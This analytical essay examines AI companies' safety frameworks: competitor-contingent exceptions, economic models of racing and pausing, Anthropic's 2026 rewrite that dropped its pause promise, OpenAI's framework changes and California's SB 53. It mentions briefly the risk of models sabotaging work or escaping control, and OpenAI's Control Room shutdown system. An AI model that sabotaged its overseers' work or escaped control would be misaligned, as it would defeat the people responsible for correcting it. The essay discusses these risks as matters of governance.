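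The defence that the harm would have happened anyway might also fail. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, because the other four operators were just as careless. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable. The comparison fits best when several models contribute to one person's injury, and they do not offer it as a full legal analysis. But it shows that a company could be responsible for a harm that would have happened without it.

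### Formal models of conditional restraint

Even if matching a careless rival can raise the total risk, a company might promise to hold back only while its rivals do. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Research from 2026 examines when such promises can last. It covers how fast companies develop AI and when they stop, not the level of their safeguards, so it applies to the competitor exceptions only by analogy.

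In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Hassabis's answer and model two competing firms. Each firm develops its technology at a constant speed until it stops, after which it can never restart. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Continued development may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. In this model, a firm behind the leader therefore adds no risk, which is a strong form of the companies' premise.

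If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends. Both stop by the point where another step, with the rival standing still, would raise a firm's profit by a percentage no greater than the risk of disaster. A firm is willing to stop there because it knows the other will see this and prefer to stop too.

Delay in learning that a rival has stopped undermines this. If the delay is too long, both firms may race forever, in which case disaster eventually becomes certain. If it is short, both eventually stop, though each would rather confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

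When each firm thinks its rival may be a reckless type that never stops, and trust is low enough, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own) ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting to see what the other does, so neither wants to stop first. Much faster detection restores the incentive to stop.

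Two months later, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled firms that can slow down, pause and restart. In the model, safety research improves at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. Firms can race at full speed or advance their capability no faster than safety improves.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race when development is level with safety. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum development speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

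| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing; permanent pacing fails |
| Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α* | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing; permanent racing by both firms fails |

In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would do better if both paced themselves. But a leader that slows down for a rival that never will, and then resumes racing once the rival catches up, earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. A firm in that position races because it expects its rival to race, even though it would prefer both to hold back.

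Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater and firms are more patient. It is harder to sustain when it starts too late. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing even under the strategy designed for cooperation, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

The threat of a future race can also hold the firms back. In the middle range, each firm can pace itself as long as the other does, and race forever if the other ever races. This suggests a better defence of the competitor exceptions than the claim about total risk. A company has less to gain from relaxing its safeguards first if it knows that its rivals will then relax theirs.

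The existing clauses are not well designed to deter a rival. The threat in the model works partly because a race would endanger both firms, whereas OpenAI promises to adjust only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. OpenAI also says only that it "could" adjust, and an uncertain response is a weaker deterrent. A threat to race forever would also be a poor basis for a safety policy, because the company would have to carry it out if the threat failed.

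Hidden progress weakens the deterrent further. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it. A firm could then race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival responded. If the danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay before rivals see a new model. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, and at levels in between it survives only if the delay is short. Outside evaluators working within AI companies could shorten the delay by revealing what unreleased models can do.

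*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why firms race: they discount the future, they do not bear all the harm from a shared danger, and they want to win. The competitor exceptions mainly address the third. The shared danger would remain a problem even if no company feared losing its place, because each would still ignore the harm to everyone else.

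### An experiment on matching unsafe choices

People may copy a rival's risky behaviour for reasons that these models leave out. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a simple race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Every race lasted at least five rounds and could end after any round from then on.

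Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the baseline case of the fullest regression. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically weaker.

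The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. An important difference from the companies' situation is that an unsafe choice in the game endangered only the player who made it. Players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move even though that move did not reduce the risk of copying it.

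## How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an exchange that quotes the original clause. Under that clause, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. "Scaling" means training more capable models, so the promise covered development as well as release.

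The safety procedures came in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with modest skills make a biological weapon. It included a security standard to protect the model's weights from theft and a deployment standard to protect against misuse. Under the October 2024 version, a model for general use had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards, while internal use and testing required access controls and monitoring.

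Anthropic later described the whole policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This was a promise about absolute risk, since Anthropic's own models had to stay below a set level of risk whatever other companies did. But an exception let Anthropic lower its requirements because of a rival's conduct. The exception was narrow at first and became broader in October 2024.

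Anthropic kept the promise to pause through four versions, but it loosened some of the rules the promise depended on. In October 2024 it decided that an early ability to act autonomously would prompt further testing rather than automatically trigger stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring its security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone making a weapon was more likely to get past a model's filters than to steal the model, which is reasonable for that danger. Over the same period it also added thresholds, including one for automated AI research.

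Anthropic never defined the levels above ASL-3 in any detail, so it had promised to halt until it met standards it had not yet written. The dispute over version 3.0 is largely about those standards.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026 and called it a comprehensive rewrite. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic removed the series of future safety levels and the wording about not training or deploying without adequate safeguards. For models able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it also stopped promising an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

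Anthropic has replaced its single set of requirements with two lists. The first contains the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains the measures it thinks every leading developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The first list contains modest but real commitments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, and to protect equally strongly against the most likely routes to new ones. For models that could sabotage the work of people who rely on them, it promises to report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its own monitoring, and the overall risk. For models that could automate AI research, it plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive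 logs of its development work, tests of how its models behave, and outside review of its risk reports. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

Anthropic doesn't say in any of these plans that it will stop if it can't carry them out. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its unilateral commitments.

The recommendations in the second list are much stricter. Once a model can automate AI research, its developer should make a strong argument that neither its employees, including the chief executive, nor even a team backed by a major state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own. Anthropic expects this to require roughly Security Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. That level is meant to resist theft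 by state-level attackers. This kind of security was a condition for continuing under the old policy, but is now a recommendation.

Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it grades itself, to replace the pressure that a possible halt put on its staff. The company says these goals are "not hard commitments". By 2 April it had met two of them. One was only to launch the security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals. The company also promised a risk report every three to six months.

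### The three cases in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to delay, a set of commitments that Anthropic calls competitor-contingent. They apply in three situations, and their wording is the same in version 3.4 as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's duty | Delay promised? | What ends it |
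|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, of development and deployment as needed | The argument is strong enough, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, of development and deployment as needed | Anthropic catches up with them |
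| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily | None stated |

In the first case, Anthropic must delay only while it has a significant lead, and delaying shrinks that lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs ten months to make its model safe. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, the promise stops applying after about six months, or sooner if Anthropic decides that the remaining lead is no longer significant. Anthropic could then resume with the safety work unfinished. The promise has some value because it commits Anthropic to use its lead for safety work, but it does not commit Anthropic to finish that work before resuming.

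The second case has a better release condition, because Anthropic must reach the standard before it resumes. The standard is relative to its competitors, but it can't be very low, since those competitors must be able to argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. However, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on "all" companies with highly capable models being careful, so one careless company out of five would remove it.

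Anthropic therefore doesn't promise to delay in the case that worries it most, a close race in which at least one rival has poor safeguards. It also doesn't promise to delay in a race where it can't tell how careful its rivals are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of the situations applies, and says it will use its best judgement.

The third case imposes the weakest duty but applies most widely, because it is the only one that doesn't depend on a highly capable model. It can therefore cover models already on sale. For example, if a rival found a cheap and much better way to block requests for help with weapons, Anthropic would have to try to match it.

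### The "highly capable" bar

Both promises of delay apply only if Anthropic judges a model to be highly capable, meaning that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress as a whole accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

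The second route requires progress at twice the normal rate, or two years' worth in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, which makes the effective scale of training nine times larger. At twice that rate, it would become 81 times larger in a year (nine times nine).

Williams and Freund call this "a very high bar". On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach even the old threshold of automating an entry-level researcher's work. However, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy updates that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

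The bar also excludes models that are dangerous in other ways. A model that could design new biological weapons but not automate AI research would not require Anthropic to delay anything, however far ahead the company was, although the old promise covered such a model.

Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach in July 2026. Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress only with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

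For example, suppose progress on some index had never exceeded 15 points a year before AI began to contribute. Other sources of progress then dry up, so the pace would be 7 points without AI but is still 15 with it. Under version 3.1 this would count as a doubling, because 15 is more than twice 7. Under version 3.4 the pace would have to reach 30. Anthropic says that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives less reason to expect it. The new version is probably a better definition of runaway progress, but Anthropic's promise to delay depends on the same definition, so the revision also narrowed that promise.

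The bar may still matter fairly soon. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the old policy's top thresholds within two years, including one for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

### A lower starting point

According to Williams and Freund, the deepest change is to Anthropic's default safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors lacked similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

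The table compares the two policies when Anthropic lacks the safeguards that a model calls for.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help create new biological weapons, and no rival is close | Halt | No promised delay |
| The model could automate AI research, and no rival is close | Halt | Delay while a significant lead lasts |
| The model could automate AI research, and every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Halt | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
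| The model could automate AI research, and a careless rival poses a serious risk to the world | Anthropic may lower its requirements | No promised delay |
| The model could automate AI research, and the rivals' safeguards are unknown | Halt | No promised delay |

The last row may be the most important, because companies know so little about one another's safeguards. The old policy let Anthropic relax its requirements only if it had reason to believe that a rival was careless. The new one requires Anthropic to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. When Anthropic knows too little about its rivals to judge, it can now continue, whereas before its requirements would have stayed in place.

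This default also usefully encourages openness from any rival that wants Anthropic to hold back, because that rival would have to show that its own safeguards were strong. But rivals that would rather see Anthropic proceed, or that don't care, can stay silent.

### Where press summaries differ from the text

Much of the press coverage was right about the main change, but some of it made the old promise sound stricter than it was. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, TIME reported that Anthropic had promised never to train a system unless it could "guarantee in advance" that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic had actually promised to implement measures that would, by its own assessment, keep risk at an acceptable level. TIME also wrote that the old policy "categorically barred" training above a certain level without appropriate safeguards, which leaves out the exception for a rival's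 conduct.

The Wall Street Journal's headline, "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", is fair if it refers to promises about future models, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that Anthropic had weakened protections on models it was already selling.

Appendix A contains a second promise to delay, for the case where competitors have strong safeguards, so Anthropic's pauses aren't limited to times when it is ahead. The appendix sets out when Anthropic must delay and leaves it free to delay in other cases. Mowshowitz's summary overstates the remaining commitment. He writes that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first", but the new policy doesn't require anyone else to go first. He acknowledges this later in the same post, where he says that Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds before its rivals.

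### Revisions from April to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, from 2 April, it wrote that Appendix A does not prevent it from choosing not to train or deploy models in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. According to its update log, this was already true of version 3.0, and the new wording only made it clearer.

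The statement usefully corrects the idea that Anthropic had renounced pausing. It adds no duty, since any company is free to stop its own work, and "strongly consider" is one of the weaker phrases in these frameworks. There is also no trigger that would let an outsider say Anthropic should have considered a pause and didn't.

On 29 April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight body that must approve some risk reports, the power to request an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic had to obtain an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and important information had been redacted from it. Version 3.3, from 26 May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to concern catastrophes "far beyond" COVID-19 and now includes comparable ones. However, a model must now be able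 to substitute for scarce world-class experts to meet it, whereas before it had to significantly help a team.

Version 3.4, the newest on METR's list, took effect on 8 July. Besides changing the threshold for automated research, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. It also reduced access inside the company, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Fully unredacted reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, and those staff get a version with minimal redactions. None of these revisions restored the promise to pause.

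### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies the change mainly by citing a collective-action problem, in which the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do and no company can remove it alone. If Anthropic paused while others trained and released models with weak protections, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy, and the world could end up less safe. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

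In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained why the old plan had become hard to follow. It had expected that reaching a capability threshold would be a clear event that would persuade governments and other companies to act, but in practice the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

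Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the highest security standards seemed unattainable. According to RAND's report on protecting model weights, its top level, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

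Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, makes a more detailed case in a post on LessWrong. He helped METR develop the original idea of such policies in 2023 and is married to Anthropic's president, so he is well informed but far from neutral. He says his views are his own.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with a partial success. Making Claude resist attempts to extract help with weapons took work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have made it as resistant without a public goal. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he considers the goal achievable. By contrast, he thinks Anthropic could not have protected the weights from state-backed attackers within a couple of years without pausing for a long time or restricting its models so heavily that the effect was similar. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to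 work or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon.

He also argues that the threat of a pause distorted the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop, which would set the company back badly and bring little public benefit. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

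This is a serious objection to any halt commitment that a company enforces on itself, and it comes from someone who watched the process from the inside. But Appendix A has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Anthropic must delay only if it decides that a model is highly capable and that the company has either a lead or careful competitors, so it still has a commercial reason to decide otherwise. Having an outside body judge whether a model had crossed the threshold would address the problem more directly. Anthropic says outside oversight of all leading developers would be the best way to implement its recommendations, but it has not given anyone that role for its own promises.

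Karnofsky also expects a pause by one company alone to fail as a warning. In the political climate of early 2026, he thought it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help competitors raise money and recruit staff. He compares the situation to a game in which the winning player can most credibly offer a draw. He rejects the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back. He says some companies close to the frontier would see another's pause as an opportunity. These companies resemble the reckless type in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whose possible presence can keep everyone racing.

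He would favour pausing alone in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but they depend on the politics and evidence of the moment, and he doubts that anyone could write them into a reliable rule beforehand. He also doubts that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is some evidence that a company will stop even if it loses ground to competitors, but not that a written threshold will make it stop.

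Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued more bluntly that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He denied that the change was a U-turn. Kaplan said that if all competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better. That is broader than the policy's text, in which Anthropic promises delay in this situation only for highly capable models. He also spoke of a scenario in which others go ahead and Anthropic adds no risk of its own. This might be nearly true for misuse by people who already have an equally good model, but it poorly describes the risk from a model that could itself escape control.

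Much of the case depends on whether a careful company does more good at the frontier than harm by helping to push it forward. Anthropic can point to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, and to companies that later built similar filters against biological weapons. This is decent evidence of influence, but some of that influence came from the policy that contained the promise to pause, so it doesn't show that Anthropic will have as much influence without that promise.

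### The dispute over broken promises

Many critics accepted that Anthropic could not have kept the old promise, but objected to how the company had used it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka says employees also told him they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers. He thought this level of security was unachievable, and says they dismissed his doubts.

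Most of these conversations were private, so outsiders have only Habryka's account of them, but the exchange that contains the original clause was public. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic seemed not to have read it. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had only been describing the policy's conditions, not saying that Anthropic would never change them. His words fit that reading, though many people would have taken a commitment to pause to mean that Anthropic would keep to the conditions when they became inconvenient.

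Some Anthropic employees conceded part of the complaint. Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that the company had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, another employee, thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example, but agreed that the company's tone and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

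The complaint matters because people may have acted on that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued, in a discussion that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, arguing that the voluntary commitments were meant to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

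Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its promises, and to do so before the time came to keep them. He still counts the promises as broken, and expects the episode to make agreements among companies, and between companies and governments, harder to reach. He says Anthropic should now describe itself as "intending" to do things rather than as "committed" to them. He also says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant sacrifice to itself.

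Karnofsky answers that a strong presumption against loosening any commitment makes companies afraid to correct mistakes. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he known how people would treat it. This is fair advice for companies writing new policies, but it is less persuasive as a defence of replacing the old one. Without a legal penalty, the old promise was enforced mainly by the disapproval he complains of and the trust Anthropic would lose by breaking it.

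I.M.J. McInnis, in a comment Mowshowitz also quotes, objects that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as beyond its control, when its own leaders have helped to shape it by speaking dismissively of a pause. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only regulation can solve the collective-action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. The old exception came with a promise to press the US government for regulation. Under the new policy, if Anthropic justifies proceeding by comparison with rivals, its risk report must describe what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. Anthropic separately promises to "strive" to advance its recommendations.

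### Whether the old promise was ever unconditional

Defenders of the change say Anthropic never made an unconditional promise. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not have similar ones. METR's original 2023 proposal also included an exception for a company whose rivals rushed ahead.

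The claim is true, but it is not enough to support the defence. METR's clause would have allowed a company to continue only after it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would also have had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks the clause was written with too much confidence that tests would clearly reveal danger. Even so, the exception was demanding, and readers would not have taken it as permission to carry on as usual.

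Anthropic's first exception was for something close to an imminent global catastrophe. For the policy's first 13 months, the company could not set aside its promise because of ordinary competition without amending it. The broader exception added in October 2024 applied only when a dangerous rival had weaker safeguards. If Anthropic reached dangerous capabilities first, or if its rivals were careful, the promise to halt still applied. Version 3.0 removed the promise in those cases too, except for two narrow cases in Appendix A.

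Anthropic could get out of its promise from the start, and it did so by amending its framework, without ever claiming that a rival had triggered the exception. Every company with a framework can amend it, so the right to amend doesn't show that this promise was weaker than others or that readers were foolish to rely on it.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception. He rejected this partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, one based on achievable goals and the other on whatever would make risk very low. He also feared that invoking the exception under pressure would cause no public alarm and would teach other companies that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. Changing the policy early and explaining the change at length seems better than changing it just before a release, but it also meant that Anthropic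 gave up the promise before anyone could learn whether the company would have kept it.

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0 but came to view it more favorably. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because reporting high risk will not attract the scrutiny that breaking a pledge would. They are less worried about this than others are because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They value the roadmap and the risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

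Williams and Freund compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and rely on the exception, or drop it openly and add new measures. They prefer the last because it is honest, and because relying on the exception would tempt Anthropic to claim that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. They leave out a fourth option, which was to keep the promise to halt except when a rival is careless. Karnofsky would object that Anthropic can rarely know how careful its rivals are, and might have to make a very damaging pause that nobody thought wise. That is a real drawback, but this option would have kept the promise where the collective-action argument is weakest. Williams and Freund suggest smaller additions, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level of ability.

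Their verdict also depends on what other companies do. They hope others will copy the risk reports and roadmaps, but fear some will copy only the weaker commitments. Meta dropped its promise to stop development less than three months after Anthropic's rewrite, though any connection is a guess.

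## Who can change the commitments and what the law enforces

A company can get out of a halt commitment by rewriting it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. To use a competitor exception instead, the company has to make claims about a rival that an outsider may be able to disprove. An amendment requires no such claims. The company only has to follow its own procedure for changing the document, which mostly specifies who approves a change and what the company publishes about it.

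### Who may rewrite each framework

Anthropic has the clearest procedure. Under its current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. It doesn't have to give advance notice, so the public may not hear of a change until it is in force.

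The Trust has less power over changes to the policy than it has elsewhere in the policy. Its approval is required for any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, but the board can delete that requirement without the Trust's agreement, as long as it consults the Trust first.

Anthropic also has an outside party check about once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer would presumably pass a change that removed an important promise if the right people had approved it and the log recorded it.

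Changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework go through the company's usual process, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. Several officers, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties. The legal department runs that process and determines which updates are necessary. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which sounds more like informing them than asking for their consent. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons for them.

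Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the company isn't following it. The framework does not appear to name anyone who must approve changes. Google's past changes include adding the sentence about other companies' protocols in February 2025 and removing it that September.

Meta made the largest single change. In April 2026 it replaced its whole framework with a document under a new title that no longer includes its explicit promise to stop development. Meta did not need outside permission to do this, and neither would the other three companies. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to explain such changes publicly, but they can still make them.

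### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can also change its rules without amending the document that contains them. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was "in the process of rewriting" the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It gave no date, and said only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

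OpenAI changed its framework more in the April 2025 edition than Axios and Constantin implied when they wrote that most of it dated from 2023. OpenAI also expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level.

The update had not come by 1 September, so OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the 2025 text. Four weeks later it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines in which it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI made this a firm rule, it would reverse the usual burden of proof, because training would stop unless someone had made the case for continuing. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

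No new edition appears to have followed by the end of November. OpenAI's *Safety* page, which lists the company's posts on the subject, showed none between 7 October and 9 November. OpenAI did revise the Model Spec in that period, but that document is separate from the framework. It describes how models should behave and does not determine when the company must stop training them. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, such as honesty and harm minimisation.

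OpenAI has meanwhile changed its practices considerably. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November policy statement, describes a safety-case process that calls for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and a system called Control Room that can cut off a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Control Room makes a halt easier to carry out, even when a research project has no shutdown mechanism of its own, but it doesn't settle when someone must order one.

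A company can abandon a rule published in a blog post more quietly than it can amend a framework. For example, OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes has no version number or change log. OpenAI may follow this rule more faithfully than many formal commitments, but if the company dropped it, outsiders might notice only that later posts no longer mentioned it.

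News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour.

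The advantage of a shared limit over a company's framework is that no company could loosen it alone. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

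### California's duty to comply

California was the first American state to give a published framework legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework.

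Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked criticism, but it now has a legal duty to comply, and the state's attorney general can sue it if it doesn't. The statute also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Employees who manage the most serious risks are protected if they report violations, which matters because outsiders can rarely see what happens before a release.

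The company still largely decides what its framework says. SB 53 lists subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't prescribe a threshold, require a commitment to halt, or forbid the release of a dangerous model. It can hold a company to a written commitment to stop, but if the company commits only to weighing the risks and using its judgement, that is all the law can enforce.

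A developer can change its framework without anyone's approval, and the statute allows changes that weaken it. The developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of making a material change, so it could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the change a few weeks later. But it must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of the model's release, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which would make the change hard to hide.

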